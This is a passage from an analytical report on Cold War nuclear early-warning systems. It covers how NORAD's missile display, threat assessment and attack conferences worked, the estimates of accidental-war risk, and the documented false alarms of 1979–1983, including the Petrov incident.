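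With illustrative prior odds of 1 to 1,000, one satellite report with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the chance of an attack only to even, which is a poor basis for sending a president a high-confidence message. Treating intelligence as equal to a sensor, as the formula does, would make sense only if the crisis itself had made an attack about 1,000 times more likely than on an ordinary day.

Blair also reported that NORAD had begun to worry that saboteurs might disable a sensor just before an attack, so in a nuclear crisis it would count an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. An attacker does have a motive to blind the radars, but equipment also fails for ordinary reasons, and the more often it fails, the weaker an outage is as evidence of an attack. For radars that staff keep running on altered parts, this rule could lead NORAD to treat a maintenance problem as evidence of war.

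Barrett and colleagues cite an account in which Russian radars can trigger an attack signal without satellite confirmation, but the criteria for identifying targets may then be stricter and the tracking time longer. Requiring stronger radar evidence when satellite confirmation is missing makes more sense than accepting weaker evidence because tensions are high.

An assessment should still consider the political setting, because attacks are more likely in a crisis. But a crisis also produces more false signals. Marsh thought that multiple errors became more likely as activity around a possible threat increased. In a crisis, then, the prior odds of an attack should go up and the likelihood ratios should come down, but nobody can say very precisely by how much.

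The official alert level is also an unreliable guide to the prior. Barrett and colleagues list three occasions on which American forces raised their alert level to DEFCON 3 or higher: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Middle East war of 1973, and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which had nothing to do with a Russian missile attack.

A low prior can also mislead. Marsh worried that after decades of peace an attack would seem unthinkable, and that operators might hesitate when one came. An enemy planning a surprise attack has good reason to avoid raising alarm beforehand. With North Korea, a lack of warning signs may be very weak evidence that no attack is coming. Hensley and colleagues wrote in 2015 that American satellites photographed the country only intermittently and that its mobile launchers were very hard to find. The first sign of an attack could therefore be the heat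 of the rocket.

Two officers who see the same data can therefore reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. If a message gives only "high confidence", the recipient cannot tell how much of that confidence came from the sensors and how much from the news.

### How large the attack is

Officers judge an attack's size by counting missile tracks, and the count starts low because satellites can detect only missiles that have already launched. An attacker may also have to spread out the launches because, as Marsh notes, planners must time warheads so that their explosions do not interfere with one another. Ten tracks in the first minute may therefore be the whole attack or the start of a much larger one.

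Radars add to the count in stages. In the sequence Hart and Goldwater described in 1980, coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and the northern radars would detect land-based missiles several minutes later. The North Dakota radar, which Marsh describes as very accurate, would detect the land-based missiles only in the last part of their flight, so some of the best information on the attack's size would arrive when a president had little time left to use it.

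Many large missiles carry several warheads, so 50 missiles might carry 50 warheads or several hundred. After the main engines stop, the final stage may manoeuvre for several hundred seconds, releasing each warhead on a slightly different path. Its small engine is much harder for a satellite to detect than the main engines. Until radars can track the separate warheads, officers have to estimate their number from the type of missile, which is itself an inference.

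The count can also be too high. Marsh reports that four or five missiles sometimes looked like 30, especially when there was debris. If a satellite and a radar placed the same launch in slightly different positions, the system could display two launches. These problems were known in 1985, when the Air Force was planning to give the coastal radars more power, partly to improve their counts.

Marsh argues that a large count makes it easier to decide whether the threat is genuine. This is right for natural false alarms, because sunlight is very unlikely to produce what looks like 200 rockets on plausible paths. The argument fails when one fault has produced all the tracks, because together they amount to only one report. In November 1979, simulated data that had entered NORAD's computers by mistake gave false indications of a mass raid. People design simulations to resemble the attack they expect,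 so neither the number of missiles nor their convincing pattern was evidence that the raid was real.

A count of tracks that stops growing is ambiguous too. Hart and Goldwater expected that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in a war. If no new tracks appear after that, the enemy may have finished launching, or the radars that would have detected the next wave may have been destroyed.

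### What the attack is aimed at, and why

A missile's target is inferred from its predicted impact point, which is really an area. The first estimate is very broad because a missile whose engines are still burning could go further or turn slightly. Officers call the region it might reach a "threat fan". In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Sensors detected the missiles, and one of them generated what Hart and Goldwater call "an unusual threat fan", which led to a threat assessment conference.

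The area where a missile could land shrinks once its engines stop. But at intercontinental range, an error of one metre per second in its measured speed still moves the predicted impact by several kilometres. An error of ten metres per second, for example, could move it by about 50 kilometres. Montana's missile silos are scattered around Great Falls, a city of about 60,000 people. An error area that size could cover the city, the air base beside it and dozens of silos.

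An attack's targets are easier to identify when there are more tracks. If the error areas of several hundred warheads cluster around the silos, the pattern is hard to explain unless the silos are the targets, even though no single warhead has an obvious target. One or two warheads don't form such a pattern, so officers have the least evidence when an attack is small, which is also when they have the most reason to doubt it.

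Some newer weapons make the prediction less reliable. In a 2021 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, NORAD's commander said Russia had fielded its first two intercontinental missiles with hypersonic glide vehicles in December 2019. These vehicles can steer through the upper atmosphere, and the commander expected them to make it harder to give useful warning and assess an attack.

The impact area can be estimated from physics, but naming a target within it requires a guess about what the enemy wants to hit, and explaining the attack requires a guess about what the enemy hopes to gain. Each step adds doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that officers are 95 percent sure of the tracks, 80 percent sure that such tracks are heading for the silos and 70 percent sure that an attack on the silos would be an attempt to disarm the United States. They should then be only 53 percent sure of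 the whole account, though the president may receive it as a single sentence.

The president's choice depends most on the last judgments in that chain, about targets and intent. Whether radars count 200 warheads or 220 will hardly affect the decision, but changing the predicted target from the missile silos to a naval base removes most of the pressure to launch before impact. A wrong judgment about intent could matter even more. The same radar track of one warhead heading for Washington could come from an attempt to kill the president before a larger attack, a limited strike meant to force an end to a conventional war, or a launch by a submarine crew without orders. The first might persuade a president to act within minutes, while the last would be a reason to call the other government and wait. If the missile was launched from the open ocean, officers might not be sure which government to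 call.

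## The three emergency conferences and what is said in them

During the Cold War, officers discussed a missile report in up to three telephone conferences: missile display, threat assessment and missile attack. Hart and Goldwater described all three in October 1980, and Marsh described them again in March 1985, after NORAD had changed some of its rules. No later public document gives as much detail, and current practice may differ.

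Four command posts took part from the start: NORAD, the NMCC in the Pentagon, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles until Strategic Command replaced it in 1992.

### The missile display conference

A display conference opened when a command post received an indication that needed explaining. According to Marsh, the duty officer at any of the four posts could call one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the same year that the NMCC set up the call while NORAD was contacting the sensor sites. The call could start almost at once because the participants were duty officers already at their desks.

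Four centres inside Cheyenne Mountain helped establish whether an indication was real and whether it threatened North America. The Missile Warning Center asked the sensor site whether its report was valid. The Space Center checked the object against more than 4,000 already in orbit, the Solar Center reported solar activity, and the Intelligence Center added any relevant intelligence, such as notice of a Soviet test. An announced test still went through the whole procedure, partly because NORAD used live launches to test its own system. NORAD also held routine display conferences when crews moved or reconfigured a sensor, because this could produce odd readings.

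The NORAD commander ended the call after deciding that the data showed a threat or that they showed none. Marsh allowed about two minutes for this, including the check with the sensor site. That fits a declassified chronology held by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, which shows a display conference on 6 June 1980 lasting from 19:51 to 19:53 Greenwich time. The official description gives no way to end the call if the data remain ambiguous, so officers who could not explain an indication presumably had to keep talking or move up to the next conference.

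Forces could start moving while the duty officers were still conferring. The head of Strategic Air Command had authority to send bombers into the air to protect them, without waiting for a more senior conference. In the June 1980 case, some crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, although the alarm never reached the threat assessment stage, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

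### The threat assessment conference

If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, the next call brought in more senior people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They were to determine the nature of the threat and order preliminary steps to help forces survive, such as preparing bombers for take-off.

The commander's judgment was supposed to trigger this conference, but the Pentagon also helped start it. On the night of 14 March 1980, the two headquarters convened one together over the Kuril Islands launches mentioned earlier, according to a memo by William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. The memo, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), placed Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon inside one missile's threat fan.

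Accounts differ on how much evidence the conference required. Marsh wrote that by 1985 NORAD would probably not call one unless the sensor site confirmed what NORAD's own screens showed, but that it did not have to wait for a second kind of sensor. The model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) requires a second sensor system at this stage. In Marsh's account, which is closer to the events, the chairman could join a call about an attack that only a satellite had detected.

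These calls could be short. One on 21 June 1978 lasted from 4:42 to 4:49 p.m. and ended when NORAD found a computer error in the North Dakota radar system. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, considered an attack very unlikely from the beginning, because that radar came near the end of the warning sequence and other sensors should have detected the missiles first. The White House communications switchboard joined in the same minute the conference opened, so the president's staff could learn of a warning well before the procedure called for the president to join.

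Calling the conference also triggered other actions. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, the NMCC duty officer convened one to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater found that the call nevertheless prompted the Pacific Command's flying command post to prepare for take-off, as such calls normally did. The aircraft took off after the NORAD commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

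### The missile attack conference

The third call added the president and all the other senior officials. Hart and Goldwater say only that it followed "if the threat persists". Marsh first says, more strictly, that the NORAD commander convened it after assessing an attack with high confidence. In Marsh's timelines, however, the commander convenes it whether confidence is high or low, and the level depends on whether a second kind of sensor has reported. A president might therefore join to respond to a confirmed attack, or to hear about one that is still in doubt. Doubt is more likely with a submarine-launched missile, which leaves little time for confirmation.

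Neither account explains how such a conference would end if the president ordered nothing. Marsh does suggest that if the computers predict an impact in 10 minutes and officials are still talking after 15, with no explosion, there was probably no missile. This test is reliable, but it requires leaders to wait past the predicted impact, which launching under attack is meant to avoid.

No American missile attack conference had taken place by 1985, and Barrett and colleagues knew of none by 2013, so the public descriptions of it describe a plan. Warnings have nearly reached a president by other routes. In November 1979, Brzezinski was about to telephone President Jimmy Carter when NORAD's warning proved false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

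### Newer names and an unreleased script

The 2011 Strategic Command instruction uses different names for the conferences. In a passage quoted by Hayes, the part of the NORAD command centre that matches sensor reports also joins "National Event and National Threat conferences". These sound like successors to the display and threat assessment conferences, but no public document confirms this or describes who joins each conference, what triggers it and how it ends.

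The government has not released the script for the strategic conferences. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the first speaker gives a conclusion or describes the sensor readings, or whether anyone asks the participants whether they have doubts.

The nearest public equivalent is the script for the First Detect First Report call, used in theatre warning. The crew gives its call sign and tells everyone to stand by for a launch report, repeats this, and then announces "a Single or Multiple" launch from the nearest country. In an exercise, the crew says "exercise" three times first.

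The crew or the Missile Warning Center then takes a roll call of the recipients. If one does not answer, the caller says "Nothing Heard", continues down the list and normally tries that recipient later on another line. After giving its summary, the center polls the main regional recipients again. A recipient who has enough information may leave by saying "Break, Break" and signing off. If the center cannot take part, the crew that made the first report runs the call and gives the summary.

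As Hayes quotes the poll, recipients are asked only to acknowledge the report, not to say whether they agree with it or have contrary evidence. A full set of acknowledgements therefore shows only that the message arrived, though a listener could easily mistake the quick replies for agreement. The opening words also present the launch as a fact and attribute it to a country, which may simply be the nearest one if the missile was fired at sea. The strategic script may well leave more room for doubt, since participants in those conferences have to judge whether the report is true.

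### The minutes left for discussion

Marsh added the conferences to the detection and assessment timetable given earlier. The same assumptions apply, including that a launch order takes three minutes to carry out.

| | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Display conference can begin | 2.5 minutes after launch | 2.5 minutes after launch |
| Attack conference begins, if the second sensor reports early | 6.5 minutes after launch | 6.5 minutes after launch |
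| Last moment to order retaliation | 27 minutes after launch | 9 minutes after launch |
| President's time, if the second sensor reports early | 20.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| President's time, if it reports late and the president waits for it | 17.5 minutes | None |

For the land-based missile, the first two conferences take about a minute each in the faster case. They use up almost none of the president's time, because officers hold them while waiting for the radars anyway. But the officers therefore do much of their talking before radar data can confirm or contradict the satellite data. The attack conference then takes about one of the president's 20.5 minutes.

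For the submarine missile, Marsh thought officers might have to rush through each conference in 30 seconds. That is enough time to read out a conclusion and hear an objection, but hardly enough to investigate the objection. Marsh also thought carrying out a launch order would more realistically take six minutes, which would remove even the president's 2.5 minutes.

The timetable also leaves out the time needed to find the president, connect a secure line and explain the call, so the real figures could be worse. In October 1979 the NMCC telephoned Odom at four in the morning about an apparent submarine launch off Oregon. He later told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

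### What reaches the president

By the time the president joined, several people and computers would already have interpreted the sensor readings and tracks. In 1980 the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts, according to Hart and Goldwater. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. These included the northern radars, so the Pentagon depended on NORAD for radar evidence of an attack by land-based missiles.

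Marsh repeats this description in one passage, but writes in another that the NMCC and its backup received only a summary from NORAD. If the second passage is right, staff at the NMCC, the president's main point of contact, could not check any of the evidence themselves.

The president would hear the commander's assessment, with its confidence rating, and a description of the attack. Officers would then present responses that war planners had already prepared. No public account describes the president examining sensor tracks, and few presidents could make sense of them in the time available. A president who doubted the summary would have to ask someone on the line what evidence supported it, and that person might also have received only a summary.

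The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) uses "mistaken launch" to mean a launch that a president authorises in response to a false warning. Codes and locks protect against people who lack authority to launch, so they would not prevent a mistaken launch, where the order is genuine.

### How often the conferences met

NORAD supplied the yearly counts for 1977 to 1983 that appear in Marsh's thesis:

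| Year | Routine conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The seven years included 17,796 routine conferences, about seven a day, and 999 on possible threats. Only six events went on to a threat assessment conference. Duty officers therefore had far more practice in dismissing indications than their superiors had in judging the few that remained.

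Marsh gives three reasons why possible threats could rise sixfold without an equal rise in danger: new and more sensitive sensors had come into service, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had revised the criteria for calling a conference. The fall in threat assessment conferences to zero after 1980 is just as hard to interpret. Marsh credits greater care throughout the system, but NORAD had also become less willing to call such a conference without confirmation from the sensor site. That stricter standard would have lowered the count even if the equipment had made just as many mistakes.

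No comparable current figures are public. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has chosen not to release false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Hayes expects that the sensors detect vastly more events now than they did then, but the number that lead to a conference is not publicly known.

### Whether the counts show a danger of war

In 1984 the mathematician Linn Sennott and her colleague Brian Crissey counted the display conferences on possible threats as false alarms. In their model, accidental war followed if officers took too long to resolve one. Marsh objected that these conferences were ordinary surveillance, which NORAD completed before any higher authority had to decide anything. She reserved the term "false alarm" for a display of missiles heading for American-defended territory that did not exist. She also objected to treating retaliation as automatic, because people evaluated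 the data at every step and a separate computer system controlled the launch procedure.

Sennott and Crissey continued the work with the political scientist Michael Wallace. In *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott 1986), they estimated that a lengthy crisis had about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack. The estimate assumed that forces were ready to launch on warning, without waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack. They argued that both superpowers believed a serious crisis would force them into that posture, because otherwise they would have almost no time to decide.

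Marsh's objection is convincing for peacetime, when officers resolved nearly all of the 999 cases without going further. It is weaker for a crisis, when what matters is how many alarms remain unexplained once time runs out. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of resolution. If officers have the same chance of resolving an alarm in each minute that passes, and take *m* minutes on average, the chance that it is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*m*). At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 display conferences. The table gives the chance that at least one of them outlasts the time for a decision, using the most likely American decision times under launch on warning from the Barrett and colleagues appendix:

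| Average time to resolve an alarm | All alarms resemble land-based missiles (20.25 minutes to decide) | All alarms resemble submarine missiles (3.25 minutes to decide) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Practically zero | 56 percent |
| 3.5 minutes | 6 percent | Almost certain |
| 6 minutes | 51 percent | Almost certain |

The three averages are the lowest, most likely and highest values that Barrett and colleagues allow, based on the earlier work. An answer near 50 percent is quite possible, but so is almost any other. For an unresolved alarm to start a war, a leader would still have to believe it and order a launch, so the 50 percent figure is best read as the chance that a leader would face that choice during a long crisis.

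Marsh made a separate estimate from the six threat assessment conferences, treating them as roughly one false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, a single false alarm could start an accidental war, which might come after as little as a year if a president acted on low-confidence warnings. Under launch under attack, two different kinds of sensor would have to give matching false alarms that overlapped for at least the three minutes needed to launch. For a 30-minute flight, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is about 27 in 525,600, and the expected wait is about 19,500 years.

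The expected wait of 19,500 years for a double false alarm assumes that the two alarms are independent. If one false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, the expected wait would fall to about a century, at one false alarm a year.

The count of one a year is doubtful too. Marsh wrote that in every case the sensor site had no sign of a launch. This cannot be right for October 1979, when the radar at the site produced the false report, or for March 1980, when the Soviet missiles were real.

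Barrett and colleagues tried to cover both countries, in calm and in crisis. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events and failures that must combine to produce an accident. In theirs, a false indication leads to inadvertent war only if officers promote it to an attack conference and a leader then decides to launch. They modelled false indications as Poisson processes, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. For each path through the tree, they multiplied the yearly rate of false indications by the probability of each further failure. These results add up to a total yearly rate of inadvertent war, *x*, and the chance of such a war within a year is 1 − e^(−*x*).

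The main assumptions were:

- The American counts from 1977 to 1983 still applied, and Russian procedures worked in much the same way.
- The chance of a US-Russian crisis in any year lay between zero and 6 percent, most likely 2 percent, and a crisis lasted 13 to 30 days.
- In a crisis, officers would treat an unresolved display conference as seriously as a threat assessment conference.
- The chance that a leader would launch on an attack-level false alarm averaged one in three in calm periods and one in two in a crisis.

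Repeated random sampling from these ranges gave an average chance of inadvertent war of about 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent. The middle 90 percent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never launch during a calm period, the average fell to about 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 percent.

Crises account for about half of the risk in the main version, although its assumptions imply an average of only about half a day of crisis a year. If both countries credibly moved their submarines far enough away that each had as much warning of a submarine-launched missile as of a land-based one, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

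There is almost no evidence for estimating how likely a leader is to decide to launch. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia did not launch. The resulting average was one in three, which seems high for a calm period. They had no case to adjust for in a crisis, so that average stayed at one half. They acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the model's estimate of the total risk may still be too low because it leaves out many ways the system could fail.

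As a check, they note that 37 years without such a war would be statistical evidence against an average risk above 8 percent a year. This rules out very little, since their whole main range is below that figure. They also assume that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. That assumption is weakest in a crisis, when false signals become more common and one unexplained alarm can make officers more likely to believe the next.

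## How people caught false warnings, and what nearly misled them

Four threat assessment conferences took place between October 1979 and June 1980. The Hart and Goldwater report and declassified memos describe what the screens showed each time and what persuaded officers that no attack was under way. Officials who had to reassure a worried president wrote much of this record, so the times it gives are more trustworthy than its praise for the system.

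### One missile off Oregon, 3 October 1979

At 4 a.m. Washington time, one of three radars on the West Coast reported a submarine-launched missile. The radar, at Mount Hebo, predicted that it would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The NMCC opened a threat assessment conference and added Odom to the call. Later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that when he picked up the phone, NORAD was repeating "we have high confidence in the system".

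NORAD may have used "high confidence" to mean only that the radar was working properly. By 1980 NORAD's procedures included a "system confidence" rating, and a working radar can still track something harmless. A few weeks earlier, the North Dakota radar had reported a high-confidence track that proved accurate, but the object was space debris falling from orbit. An official woken at four in the morning could easily take "high confidence" to mean the country was under attack.

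The duty officers checked whether another radar could see the missile, and none could. Then the predicted time of impact began to pass. Under the rules, the NMCC's duty officer should already have started a "NUCFLASH" call to bring in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it and decided against it. Odom doesn't say exactly when, but he thought four or five minutes remained when he joined, so the officer probably decided within about that time. Odom mentions no aircraft movements.

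The officer judged correctly, but he departed from the procedure to do so. If the missile had been real, the same decision would have deprived the country's leaders of their last few minutes of warning. But Odom also saw that if he had put Brzezinski and the president on the line at once, they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made".

The cause is less settled than the Senate report suggests. Hart and Goldwater blamed a rocket body about to fall from orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object seem less probable, partly because the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. He thought the cause might never be known. The senators wrote a year later and may have had a newer finding, but they do not explain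 its basis.

### Exercise data shown as a mass attack, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, NORAD's own screens showed a mass Soviet raid, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. The computers automatically sent the same picture to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the warning was false, and they began the procedures for verifying a large attack. The NMCC convened a threat assessment conference.

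Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) forwarded Brown's explanation to the White House. According to Brown, officers at Strategic Air Command and the NMCC noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The infrared satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 submarine missiles. Staff at NORAD found the same inconsistencies after about a minute, and the conference rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

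By then ten fighters and the president's flying command post had taken off, though the president was not on board. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in saying so, but Carter could check his answer. His statement is also consistent with launch crews receiving a warning without any orders.

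NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, wrote in a letter held by the archive that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

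The records appear to contradict each other on whether NORAD first judged this attack to be real. According to the headline of a 2020 National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but states that NORAD assessed its confidence that *no* strategic attack was underway. The matching time and wording suggest that both come from the same sentence, and that the headline omitted the word "no".

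Other evidence supports that reading. Writing within two weeks, Brown said that people doubted the warning after one minute and rejected it before six. The following month, NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset, though they had reason to play the incident down. A judgment that the attack was real should also have led to a missile attack conference, but Brown says that officials thought one unnecessary. Such a judgment would also have been a first. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter of seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's commander had rated his confidence in an attack as "no" in every one. NORAD most likely treated the November display as a possible attack for a minute or so and never formally assessed it as real.

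### Real missiles from the Kuril Islands, 15 March 1980

The next alarm began with real missiles. On the evening of 14 March, Washington time, sensors detected launches from a Soviet submarine area near the Kuril Islands. Launches there were not unusual, but the duty officers were worried because one missile's threat fan included part of North America.

The officers needed more measurements of the same tracks to dismiss this warning, but they didn't need a second kind of sensor. Odom reports that the conference ended after five minutes, once the officers had determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. He counted two tracks, but the senators later counted four missiles, so the officers on the call may not have known about all of them.

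Strategic Air Command changed the readiness of its forces two minutes before the conference opened, and the president's flying command post began to roll as the conference opened. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference, but he had heard enough on the line to think it was prudent.

### Random twos, 3 and 6 June 1980

The June alarms came from a fault between NORAD's computers and the screens at other command posts. NORAD constantly sent those posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

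The fault first appeared on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody took alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned six days later and lasted half an hour. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, and Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD chronology.

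| Minutes after the first false display | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | Strategic Air Command sends crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The NMCC's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The NMCC opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
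| 24 | The NMCC opens a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| About 29 | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of a launch. Its own screen took data by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD could therefore help check the warning, but it could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

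Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the displays did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving very different numbers. At one point a display listed 220 land-based missiles that had already hit their targets, which anyone in the Pentagon could reject because the building was undamaged.

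Yet the officers took half an hour to end an alarm they had stopped believing almost at once. NORAD had assessed the data as false by the fifteenth minute, but nine minutes later the NMCC still convened a more senior conference and asked for another assessment. The officers seem to have had clear steps for raising an alarm but no equally quick way to cancel one. The delay did little harm because they already thought the data was false. But if the display had been accurate, submarine missiles with a 12-minute flight would have landed at about the moment the Pentagon's screen first showed any missiles.

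The president's flying command post had meanwhile taxied into position for take-off. According to a fact sheet held by the National Security Archive, the senior watch officer stopped it there because the submarine missiles had vanished from the NMCC's display. The Pacific aircraft did take off and stayed up for several hours.

On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running the same computer configuration to try to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the NMCC's showed six and the backup post's showed 2,020. The NMCC opened a display conference after two minutes, and NORAD gave its formal "no" about 90 seconds later. The White House recorded that the president's aircraft did not move this time. Strategic Air Command did alert its crews again, and took 17 minutes to stand them down. NORAD had installed software after the first alarm to catch this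 error, but it failed to detect it.

The chip is a good but incomplete explanation, because changing zeros to twos cannot turn a row of zeros into 9,000 or six. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, told Carter soon after the first June alarm that nobody yet knew the cause. In July, Brown reported, in a sentence Carter marked with an exclamation mark, that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again.

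In response to the fault, NORAD added a display of what it was sending out, removed missile counts from its test message, and switched to a backup computer. The command posts kept a secure telephone line permanently open. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Brown assured Carter that all the command centres would now receive the same information. That made it less likely that their screens would conflict again, but it also removed one of the three reasons officers had given for rejecting the alarm.

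### Which alarm woke Brzezinski

The best-known story from these months is second-hand. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in 1996 that Brzezinski had told him about a call from Odom at three in the morning, reporting some 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called again and said there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

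The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 when it published the records in 2012. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. A version of his article republished as Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) has the November date. The details fit as follows:

| Gates's account | 3 October 1979 | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in the morning | About 4 a.m. | About 10:50 a.m. | About 2:25 to 3 a.m. |
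| 250 missiles, then 2,200 | One missile | Over 200 submarine missiles; 1,400 missiles in all | 200, 220 and 2,020 on different screens |
| Exercise data as the cause | No | Yes | No |

The call cannot have come during the October alert, because Odom's memo that day told Brzezinski that he could have been connected but was not. The November alert matches the story of the call only in its cause. It happened in the middle of a working morning, when Brzezinski was unlikely to be in bed, and officials told reporters that it had not seemed urgent enough to notify top leaders, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that top leaders had not been notified, and Odom discussed the complaint with Brzezinski that month in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. Neither Odom's nor Brzezinski's view of the complaint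 depended on a call having taken place.

June fits the hour of the call, and 2,200 is the kind of number that a chip inserting twos would produce. Gates or Brzezinski could have mistakenly given the June call the more famous cause. But June has problems too. The command posts had decided that the data were false well before three o'clock, so it is hard to see who would still have been telling Odom about an all-out attack. The 2020 Archive headline quotes Odom as writing "I monitored the call last night – eerie". If he was writing to Brzezinski, that was an odd thing to tell a man he had telephoned three times. Brzezinski's own memo to Carter about the incident does not mention a call.

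If Odom made the call roughly as Gates describes, the most likely date is 3 June 1980. Gates's account is weaker evidence than the memos for how close a false warning came to the president.

### Five missiles, 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm soon after it began using a new satellite warning system. At a bunker south of Moscow, the system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, later said the computer had given the report its highest reliability rating.

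Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He did not think that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He also knew that the ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first, because missiles launched from the United States would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. He said in interviews that he decided about five minutes after the first alarm, when he still could not prove he was right. He was proved right when no missiles appeared on radar and none landed. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

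Petrov described sirens and flashing panels, but no movement of Soviet forces. Global Issues says he defied protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. His job was to judge warnings, and he had no missiles to launch. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore overstates his role when it credits him with stopping a retaliatory launch, since senior commanders and political leaders would still have had to believe the report and act on it. He did keep a false warning from reaching them with his endorsement, at a time when they were unusually ready to believe one.

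His reasoning was sound for 1983, but it assumed that the United States would open with a large strike. A first strike with only a few warheads, perhaps to destroy Moscow's command posts before the main force arrived, would have looked much the same as the false warning in its first minutes.

### VRYAN and the danger of a first strike

Soviet leaders also had a computer model meant to estimate how dangerous their position was. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, called it VRYAN, after the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The model compared the overall strength of the two superpowers and did not detect missiles. It was based on the theory that the United States would be tempted to strike first if it gained a decisive lead.

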